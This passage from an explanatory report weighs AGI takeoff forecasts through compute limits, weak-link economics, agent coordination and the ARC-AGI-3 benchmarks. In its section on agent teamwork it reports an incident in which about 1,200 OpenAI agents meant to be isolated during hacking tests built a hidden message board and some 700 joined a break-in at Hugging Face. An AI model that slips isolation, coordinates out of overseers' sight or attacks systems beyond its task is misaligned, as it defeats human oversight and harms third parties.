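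A shortage of chips could also delay progress later, when companies want to use what they have invented. Burtsev considers a case in which superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If eight times the computing power AGI needs is available when software first makes AGI possible, hardware never becomes a limit. If only twice as much is available, the step to superintelligence takes longer, and if only three-quarters as much is available, AGI is late too. Burtsev assumes that computing capacity grows by about 28 percent a year, which is very cautious. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and higher spending have together raised it nearly fourfold a year.

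### Judgment as the last human task

Even with unlimited chips, somebody has to decide which experiments are worth running. AI researchers call the ability to choose well research taste, and many expect it to be the last part of their work that AI takes over. It is hard to train because the feedback is slow. Checking whether code runs can take seconds, but learning that a research program was a mistake may take months.

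A supporter of the scenario, writing in the comments on the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the gap between coding and research is not very large. Once AI can do all the coding, human researchers might need roughly five more years to automate the rest of AI research without its help. If automated coders made research five times as fast, that would fall to one year. The five-year estimate is a guess, and if automating research judgment would take unaided researchers 30 years, the same speedup would reduce that to six.

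Lifland and colleagues think AI's research taste may already be respectable. In the median run of their model that fits METR's estimate, AI's taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. But they inferred this from the speed of progress rather than testing it. METR found that AI still could not, on its own, make the most important contributions to training new models, and that Anthropic's researchers mostly used it as an assistant.

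Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research is much messier than the tests behind these forecasts. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts. This is strong evidence that AI is not about to do the whole job unsupervised, but weaker evidence against acceleration, since an assistant that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are easy to spot. Before METR's report, however, even researchers who took the feedback seriously had expected little from such assistance. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

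### Whether research matters most

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that these forecasts overemphasize research. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will change the economy mainly by doing an enormous amount of ordinary work. Research and development accounts for a fairly small part of economic growth, and most people work in other jobs. The United States spends roughly 3.5 percent of its output on research and development, while pay for all work makes up more than half of national income.

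Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could automate research without automating other jobs. Scientists handle equipment, manage colleagues, negotiate for resources and notice when something looks wrong. An AI that could do all of that could do many other jobs, so companies would already be selling it to everyone. If they are right, broad automation will come before any explosion in research, and its economic effects will give people the early warning that Christiano expected.

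The figures on spending are less persuasive for AI research than for research in general. A better AI can help build the next AI as well as do ordinary work, while a better drug does little to help find the next drug. AI research may also be easier to automate than most science because it takes place almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to check, and the people who would have to adopt the new tools also make them.

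So far the order of events favors *AI 2027*, because Anthropic's research appears to have sped up considerably before AI automated most ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett could still be right about where most of the value will come from. A superhuman AI researcher would not by itself build houses or care for patients, and if Hanson is right that skill at mathematics and code transfers poorly to other work, the researcher would still have to develop systems for each of those fields. That could take decades on Hanson's account or a few months on Kokotajlo's.

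## How steady gains in ability can produce sudden economic change

Most products need several kinds of work, so getting better at one kind adds little to output until the others improve too. For example, an AI that is superb at research still can't build a house. Once the slowest kind improves, output can rise very quickly even though no ability has jumped. Competition can have a similar effect. AI teams might get slightly cheaper every month while firms ignore them, then take most of the business soon after they become cheaper than people.

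### Weak links

A weak link is a necessary task that limits the output of a whole process because somebody does it badly or slowly. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 2011 Charles Jones extended the idea to goods that other industries depend on, such as electricity.

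The harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues use to measure competence, captures the idea. The coder from their example, who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, has a competence of

$$\frac{2}{1/9 + 1/1} = 1.8.$$

Making the coding ten times better raises this only to 1.98. Raising the writing score from 1 to 2 raises it to about 3.3.

Suppose an AI starts with the same two scores, and its coding score doubles every year while its writing score stays at 1. After three years its coding score is 72, but its competence has risen by less than 10 percent. If its writing score then rises from 1 to 2, its competence almost doubles, to 3.9. A benchmark that averaged the two scores would be misleading, because it would rise from 5 to 36.5 during the three years when competence barely changed, and only from 36.5 to 37 when competence almost doubled.

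The effect depends on how completely one skill can make up for another, and other formulas give very different answers.

| Formula | Skills of 9 and 1 | Strong skill ten times better | Weak skill twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (only the worst skill counts) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 1.98 | 3.3 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary average | 5 | 45.5 | 5.5 |

With the geometric mean, improving the strong skill tenfold more than triples output, so a jagged AI would be very useful. The minimum suits a rocket, where the weakest part limits the whole, and the ordinary average suits a business that can sell either code or essays. Imas and colleagues chose the harmonic mean for their example rather than estimating it from data.

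Some test results seem to fit the weak-link pattern. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 and early 2026 in which models correctly completed 67 percent of one-step professional tasks but only 24 percent of multi-step tasks. If each step succeeds 67 percent of the time, a task with three or four steps succeeds 20 to 30 percent of the time. The match is only suggestive because the two tests used different tasks. Newer models would probably do better on both.

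### When the last bottleneck goes

Firms can give people the tasks that AI does poorly, but those people may then limit growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size while everything else expands. Restrepo accepts that which work is a bottleneck will depend on what people want in the future.

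In this model, AGI means that computers can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, though the amount needed may be too expensive to be practical. If computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot supply an ever-growing amount of any kind of work. From then on, output grows as fast as computing power. Wages stay above zero because each worker saves some computing power, but they cannot rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Workers' share of income therefore falls toward zero, even though average wages end up higher than before AGI.

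These results describe the distant future, so they leave open how abrupt the change would be. The longer a bottleneck lasts while computing power accumulates, the more output jumps when AI removes it. Suppose, for example, that output is the harmonic mean of two kinds of work. AI does the first with 100 units of computing power, and people do the second, supplying 1 unit. Output is 1.98. If AI becomes able to do the second kind with as little computing power as the first, the economy can split its resources evenly between them, and output rises to 50.5. With only 3 units of computing power, the same advance would raise output from 1.5 to 2.

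That example assumes AI goes overnight from being unable to do the second task to doing it with little computing power. More likely, AI will at first need a great deal of computing power to do it. If 100 units are available, automating the second task becomes worthwhile when replacing one unit of human work takes 10,000 units. Output has risen to 3.3 by the time it takes 100, and to 50.5 by the time it takes 1. If the requirement fell by three-quarters a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate the cost of AI work does in general, the fall from 10,000 to 1 would take almost seven years. Output would grow by two thirds in the first half of that time and fifteenfold in the second, even though the requirement would fall at the same rate throughout. By Christiano's criterion this is a fast takeoff, because output grows by only about 55 percent before the first one-year doubling begins.

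Restrepo's result about workers' share of income depends on computers being able to replace all human work, including work that people value because a person does it. He argues that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks who would insist on a human therapist if a tireless system were as skilled as the world's best. Alex Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people would pay much more for a unique art print if a person had made it. The price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies. If this preference is strong and widespread, workers could keep a substantial share of income. The economist Phil Trammell, in the same interview, thought they probably would not, because machines will keep making new things to buy. A Mongolian herder centuries ago might have expected rich people to buy enough horses and yurts and then spend everything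 else on singers, because he could not foresee the goods that would be invented later.

### The cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the last bottleneck will be checking what AI has done. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result barely changes because it depends on how fast people can read, think and learn from experience. As a result, AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. This could explain why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output a user can judge in seconds.

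The number of people who can check work well may also shrink. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and firms automate those tasks first. Senior staff help to replace themselves by turning what they know into training data.

Having people check everything AI does would keep growth slow however capable AI became, but firms can stop checking once faults are rare enough. Suppose an AI does a job worth $100 to a firm, and a check that catches every fault costs $30. A fault causes $1,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $200 and other people pay the rest. Checking saves the firm money only while more than 15 percent of jobs are faulty, since 15 percent of $200 is $30. Once steady improvement takes the rate below that, the firm will stop checking, and it can then expand as fast as it can buy computing power. For society, which bears the full $1,000, checking is worthwhile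 until the rate falls to 3 percent. Catalini and colleagues worry about this kind of gap, in which measured output booms while hidden damage builds up, and they favor laws that make firms pay for more of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues' argument is strongest for work whose faults take years to appear, such as legal strategy. It is weaker where software can check the work, as when a compiler rejects code whose parts are incompatible. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence because the models have similar blind spots. That is a good reason not to have a model check its own work, but it does not apply to a compiler.

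### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas and colleagues, combines weak links with a theory of what size firms should be. Its results describe a hypothetical economy and are not forecasts.

Every worker in the model, human or AI, has a score for coordination as well as for each skill. Coordination covers anything that helps workers combine their efforts, such as passing on information without losing details. Coders and writers score 0.75, and the two coordinators score 0.97. In a firm with $m$ workers, average coordination $c$ and team competence $L$, output per worker is

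$$L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{c-1}.$$

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of dealing with more colleagues. If $c$ is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain, so a firm does best at a size of

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1.$$

| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker for each unit of competence |
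|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.58 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 |
| Approaching 1 | Grows without limit | Approaches 5.75 |

As coordination improves from 0.95 to 0.99, the best firm size grows fivefold, but output per worker rises by only 18 percent. Small improvements in coordination can therefore reorganize an industry without making it much more productive. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, with no ceiling. Greater competence raises output by the same proportion at every firm size, so it does not change the best size.

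The human part of the example shows why testing workers individually can mislead. A coordinator is the worst worker in the economy at both coding and writing, and working alone would earn 0.70 times the cost of running one copy of the AI. In a firm with six specialists, the same coordinator earns 2.41 times that cost.

### Four kinds of AI

Firms can run as many copies of the AI as they are willing to pay for, while the number of people is fixed. Firms can sell in a small market or in one too large for human workers alone to supply. Anyone who does not do paid work gets an alternative worth 0.25, which could be leisure or unpaid work at home.

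| Kind of AI | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Specialists' wage | Coordinators' wage | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 of 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

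When minimal AGI arrives, a team of coders and writers is still far more competent than the AI. AI firms, each made up of about seven copies of the AI, enter both markets, and their competition cuts the price of output in the large market by a third. Nobody loses a job, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90. Those wages buy slightly more of the large market's output than before, because its price fell proportionally more than wages did, but they buy less of anything whose price hasn't changed. Coordinators' wages buy about a fifth less of that output.

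Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than the average person. AI firms still have about seven copies. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because a good coordinator can improve the work of several very skilled machines.

Supercooperative AI scores above 1 for coordination but isn't better than the best people at every task. A single giant AI firm takes over the large market, although each copy of the AI has modest skills. About half the coordinators' work disappears because AI coordinates better than they do. Superintelligence, which is better than people at everything, leaves both coordinators without work, but all twelve specialists keep their jobs in the small market.

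The high employment in the table depends heavily on the low value assigned to not working. If that value were 1, few specialists would accept wages of 0.27 to 0.41. The last row describes AI that has only just become superintelligent, and Imas and colleagues do not say what would happen to jobs as it improved further.

Firm size does not necessarily keep rising once AI coordination passes 1. If demand for a product is limited, better AI can meet it with fewer copies of the AI, so the giant firm shrinks even as it produces more.

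### Gradual and sudden job losses

To compare ways workers can lose their jobs, the paper raises the value of not working to 1. In one case, specialists and AI work together in the same firm. AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm replaces its specialists a few at a time, cutting their number from 4.6 to 2.4 and then to none when skill reaches about 3.3 (the model allows fractions of a worker).

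In the other case, people and AI work in separate firms. AI skill stays at 4 and coordination improves from 0.80. When coordination is 0.85, each AI copy produces 13.7 units and each person in a human firm produces 13.8. At 0.855, an AI copy produces 13.9, a rise of about 1 percent. A person and an AI copy both cost 1 by then, so this rise is enough for AI firms to undercut the human ones, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

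More generally, when there is only one kind of human worker, job losses are gradual if mixed teams of people and AI do better than separate ones, and sudden if separate teams do better. An economy can also move from gradual losses to sudden ones. While AI coordinates poorly, people and AI may work together in mixed firms for years as jobs slowly disappear. Losses can then become sudden once AI coordinates well enough for AI-only firms to outperform the mixed ones.

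Imas (aleximas on Substack) expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. All four AI rows in the table fit this, because wages fall much further than employment. The sudden case also fits, because specialists' wages fall from 1.14 to 1 before they lose their jobs. The gradual case doesn't fit, because wages are already at their minimum and stay there while employment falls to zero.

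Gradual job losses are not necessarily easier to deal with than sudden ones. In the interview with Patel, Imas pointed out that American telephone companies took from about 1920 to 1940 to automate their operators' jobs, and that many operators ended up in worse-paid work. A sudden rise of two or three percentage points in unemployment would be a national emergency, and governments showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that they can spend quickly in an emergency.

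### Which results depend on the formulas

Imas and colleagues call their formula for output per worker "a little 'ad hoc'", and the exact numbers depend on it. If its constant were 3.5 rather than 1.75, the best firm size at a coordination level of 0.75 would be 13 instead of 6.

The threshold at 1 is more robust. The paper proves that, as a market grows without limit, firms become tiny relative to the market if AI is below the threshold, and firms about as large as the market produce almost all output if AI is above it. The proof does not need the harmonic mean or the constant of 1.75, but it assumes that output in large firms grows in proportion to some power of the number of workers. The paper acknowledges that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI providers would all hinder the emergence of a single giant firm.

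The finding that competence does not affect firm size follows almost directly from the assumption that more competence raises output by the same proportion in every firm. If skilled workers also left fewer mistakes for their colleagues to fix, greater competence would allow larger firms. If doubling a firm doubled its output, coordination would not matter, and the model would give the same output and wages as ordinary economic models of automation.

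The drop from twelve specialists to zero also depends on all the specialists being equally productive. If output instead varied across human firms from 12 to 16 units per worker, the firms would close one after another as AI coordination rose from about 0.79 to 0.91. The jobs would still disappear over a fairly narrow range, but not all at once.

Another simplification is that all the AI copies are identical, so they have the same gaps. Human teams stay competitive because a coder and a writer can cover each other's weaknesses. Real firms can combine AI models from different developers, or train one for each task, and such a team would have some of the same advantage.

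The model also leaves out the time firms need to reorganize. It calculates where the economy would settle at each level of AI ability, so "sudden" means that a small improvement in AI has a large effect, which might still take years to arrive. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly firms adopt AI, employment could decline gradually over ten years even if AI crossed the threshold in a single month.

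### How well AI agents work together now

Imas and colleagues think the economy has changed so little partly because today's AI, though very competent at many tasks, is poor at coordination. Slow adoption would also explain the lack of change. The two explanations imply different outcomes once AI agents learn to work together well, so it matters how close the agents are to doing that.

The paper cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents do the work of only 9 to 23. In the paper's example this power is the coordination score, so the best AI firm would have between two and five copies. It is not clear that people would do better on the same scale, because the paper's score of 0.75 for them is invented. Imas and colleagues also note that the estimates leave out the benefit of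 finishing sooner, which is a major reason to use many agents.

For now, giving one agent longer to think improves results about twice as much as adding agents. Ord suspects this advantage will shrink on very long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, can process about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Past that point it has to work from a summary of its earlier reasoning, much as agents in a team work from summaries of each other's work.

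Small models make especially poor teams. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested groups of them on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The effect is named after a French engineer who found that people each pull less hard on a rope when they pull together. When the agents debated, a group of any size was equivalent to at most 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. On the mathematics problems, agents did better when they could not influence one another, and the fitted formula implies that a hundred of them would be equivalent to about seven to nine independent agents. These results are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the models tested were far smaller and a multiple-choice question offers little work to divide.

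Teams of agents help most when the work can be divided. In experiments from 2025 that Imas and colleagues cite, extra agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on tasks where each step depended on the last, but raised it by about 80 percent on financial analysis, which a central agent could split into separate parts. Training an agent for that central role also helps. According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the Chinese company Moonshot did this with its Kimi K2.5 model and raised the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, from 60.6 to 78.4. The team of agents also finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

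The newest models seem better still. The newsletter Latent Space describes one GPT-6 Astra agent that managed 20 to 50 others at a time and restarted them when something went wrong. It cost about $100 over two days, for work that the writer would otherwise have given to a junior engineer at $200 to $1,000 a day. Kilo, which makes AI coding tools, found that teams of Astra agents solved hard problems better and for less money in total, because they stopped duplicating work and quit once one of them had the answer. Kilo sells software for running such teams, so its tests are weaker evidence than independent ones.

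Some of the improvement comes from better rules, with no change to the model. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, found that its agents let some files grow far too large and avoided necessary changes to important code. The company now stops agents from adding to an overgrown file until another agent has split it up. It also lets an agent break important code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why, so that agents whose work stops running can adapt. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes agents that bid virtual money for the chance to act, were paid according to their contributions, and gradually took up specialized roles. If rules like these account for much of coordination, it could improve quickly, since a company can copy good rules to every team of agents it runs.

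OpenAI's experience with agents working together is less encouraging. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher there, said in September 2026 that such teamwork deserved less than 10 percent of the credit for recent breakthroughs. Agents trained as a team easily fall into working separately, and further training does not correct this.

Agents have also worked together when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how they were being graded, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination because the agents were not doing their assigned job. The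 episode is also evidence that hundreds of agents can already organize a joint effort without a human manager.

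## Is generality one ability or many?

A model that improves at mathematics may also improve at law, negotiation and warehouse work, or it may not. If one underlying ability drives most performance, a gain in that ability improves performance on most tasks, and a large jump could change the whole economy at once. If abilities are mostly separate, as Hanson believes, developers have to build them one at a time and progress will be piecemeal. Researchers have looked for a single ability by checking whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, and whether their skills carry over to unfamiliar problems.

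### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have argued about whether human intelligence is one ability or many since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Their main tool, factor analysis, starts from a table of scores with a row for each person and a column for each test. If the columns tend to rise and fall together, a single number per person can summarize much of the table. The researcher finds the number that does this best, called the general factor, and calculates how much of the variation in scores it explains.

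Suppose there are $k$ tests and every pair of them has the same correlation $r$. In the simplest version of the method, the general factor then explains a share of

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

With six tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 50 percent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical range for people. Six unrelated tests would still give 17 percent. With the same correlations, fewer tests produce a larger share, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

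A general factor is a pattern in test scores, and it need not come from a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the pattern would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests happened to share some of them. Mental arithmetic and map reading, for example, might both use short-term memory.

### The common factor in AI scores

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI models' test scores. In an early study of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Comprehension, the largest, accounted for 33 percent of the variation the tests had in common, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

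Later studies found one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used by far the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more recent models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, 19 of which had taken all five main tests.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
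|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are larger than those for people. The forum post *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* makes a similar observation without the statistics. It argues that AI models can be ranked in nearly a single order of ability, with the leading companies' models best at almost everything and few real specialists.

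### Why a common factor may not be a general ability

The simplest alternative explanation is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose half the models in a study are old and average 30 on every test, while the other half are new and average 70. Within each generation, scores on different tests are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher pools the two generations, the correlation between any two tests is 0.8, and with five tests the common factor explains 84 percent of the variation. Yet the developers might have raised the averages from 30 to 70 by working on each skill separately.

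Size can have the same effect. A larger model can store more facts and procedures, so it may do better on every test even if its skills have little to do with one another. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. In the larger sample, size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor, and the gains shrank as models grew. Ilić and Gignac considered whether their factor might reflect achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallized intelligence, psychologists' term for accumulated knowledge, and they found little sign of fluid intelligence, which people use on new problems.

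The models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers aim for good scores on the same benchmarks. A model whose training data covers more of every subject can score higher in all of them without having greater underlying ability.

Comparing models from the same period removes some of these problems. Krakauer did this with four tests and found that the common factor explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among later models, which companies had begun to train specifically for reasoning. The drop is weak evidence that skills were separating, because the later group contained just four models. If four models got completely random scores on four tests, the largest factor would typically explain about 60 percent of the variation.

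Factor analysis also can't detect a gap that all the models share. If no model can remember what a customer said last week, they all score zero on a test of it, and scores that don't vary can't be correlated with scores on other tests. AI models could therefore differ from one another along a single dimension and still have extremely uneven abilities by human standards. Researchers have to compare the models with people to find out whether they do.

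### Ten abilities compared with an adult's

Hendrycks and colleagues make this comparison in their definition of AGI. They started from a theory of human abilities in which a general factor sits above broad abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, which in turn sit above narrow skills. They score each broad ability out of ten, and have published results for GPT-5 and for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

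| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Five of the ten scores supplied 27 of the 30 points gained, and three did not change, whereas a single underlying ability should have raised them all together. In an adult, full marks in mathematics combined with an inability to form any lasting memories would suggest a neurological disorder. Some of the unevenness comes from product design, since a developer can add audio input or a faster chip without making a model smarter, but this is a less convincing explanation for the memory score.

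The total score hides most of this. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes the problem to using an ordinary average. GPT-5 would score zero under the harmonic mean, which Imas and colleagues use for competence.

### Unfamiliar games

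*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-ability definition requires a system to cover many areas, but not to cope with something new. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to cope with something new through small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that developers had been able to fit their systems to earlier versions made of fixed puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

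A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves it needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of moves a human needs divided by the number the model needs, with the result squared and capped at 1. A model that takes three times as many moves as a person gets 11 percent. People solved all 135 games on the first attempt, while the best models scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026.

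The same model can get very different scores depending on the harness, the software that connects it to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model keep any notes it writes. Astra reached 99.9 percent with an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

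Memory mattered more than thinking time. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2 percent with no extra reasoning, oddly dropped to 17.5 percent at low effort, and reached 62.7 percent only at maximum effort. The adapter also made the runs cheaper.

Later models show the same gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's December results for the standard harness, and the higher scores come from ARC Prize's own table.

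| Model | Standard harness | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The three newest models score almost the same with the adapter, but removing it puts them more than 30 points apart and moves Fable ahead of Astra into first place. If the test measured one fixed ability in each model, changing the memory should not change their ranking. Reasoning and memory seem instead to be separate components, with the weaker one limiting the result. Tools add a third component. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, then added rules for combat and moving guards as it encountered them.

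François Chollet, who devised the tests, accepts memory settings that any customer can switch on, but not software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score, achieved with memory on, is usually the relevant one for economic purposes, because a firm buys the model together with its memory. The score from the standard harness is better evidence of how much a model can do without special setup.

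Results on the older ARC tests are also poor predictors of results on the new one. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both score 96.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and score similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7 and 83.9 percent, but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 2.55 and 72.44 percent. The squared scoring formula exaggerates that gap, and different harnesses may account for some of it, because the foundation's table mixes them.

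Narrow systems can do surprisingly well on the older tests. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC puzzles and needed about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76 percent of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 result clearly fits Goertzel and Wigmore's prediction that narrow programs would do well on tests of partial progress toward AGI.

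### Whether skill in one area carries over

The cleanest way to test whether abilities are linked is to train one and measure the others. A developer could give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and code, then compare how well that copy and one without the extra training negotiate a sale. Comparisons between commercial models are much less informative because developers change many things at once.

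One apparent failure of transfer was partly a memory problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8 percent on games that ordinary people can play. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official test harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move. When the harness kept that reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off, the score rose to 38.3 percent, which was still worse than ordinary people do.

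Other failures had more to do with the models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted their moves following the wrong rules. Their knowledge carried over but made them play worse. With a harness hand-designed for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

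Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on a private set of similar puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than the earlier Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit a model trained on that genre of game, although the test can't establish what training data Anthropic used.

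The best evidence that skills do carry over is how GPT-6 Astra plays ARC Prize's games. It turns each game into logical rules and invents a compact algebraic notation to plan its moves, which looks like mathematical and programming skill applied to a new kind of task. In ARC Prize's comparison with about 500 members of the public, it needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so it tends either to do well on a game or to fail almost completely. ARC Prize had expected models to solve the games eventually but to need far more exploration than people.

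OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, since the format had been public for five months. Even if it did not, a model that quickly learns these games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, may still be slow to learn a job in which the goal is vague and the rules depend on the people involved. ARC Prize gives this as a reason not to call Astra an AGI.

AI may improve faster at tasks that are easy to check. This is plausible because developers can train a model on millions of attempts that a computer has marked. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning were also among the three areas that improved most between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though auditory processing improved as much as mathematics. But the idea is hard to confirm, because work that is hard to check is also hard to turn into a benchmark, so rapid progress at it could go unrecorded. An Infobae columnist sees the same contrast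 in teamwork, writing that OpenAI's agents organized themselves well in July's hacking test, where they learned at once whether an attempt had worked, while AI still can't settle a conflict between a company's sales, costs and risks. That is one person's reading, and researchers would need to measure such contrasts to test it.

### People are jagged too

The economic model of Imas and colleagues relies on people having different strengths. *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay that accompanied the model, gives evidence for this, according to Infobae. In a test of 100 people in six fields, from mathematics to economics, doing well in one field was a weak predictor of doing well in the others. Pairs of people with complementary strengths did 32 percent better than random pairs.

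This finding can be reconciled with a century of research on the general factor, though the two seem to conflict. Psychologists have found the general factor in many populations, and it predicts how well people do at school and at work. In the example of six tests with a correlation of 0.4, the general factor explains half of all the variation, yet a person's score on one test predicts only 16 percent of the variation in another. An employer who knew an applicant's mathematics score would still be mostly guessing their economics score.

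The kind of test matters as well. Psychologists mostly measure abilities that everyone uses, while knowledge of economics depends on having studied it. The choice of participants can also weaken the pattern. In a group of professional mathematicians and economists, the people who are best at one subject will often be ordinary at the other, even if both subjects draw on the same talent.

AI models are all trained on every subject, so they are less likely than people to specialize. If a single factor explains three quarters or more of the differences between models, a firm gains less by pairing two models than by pairing two people, because the better model is usually better at both halves of the job. Imas and colleagues cite research by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem solvers beat groups of the best individuals, who shared the same blind spots. Even a team of AI models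 from different companies will probably be less varied than a well-chosen human team.

### How far the evidence favors each view

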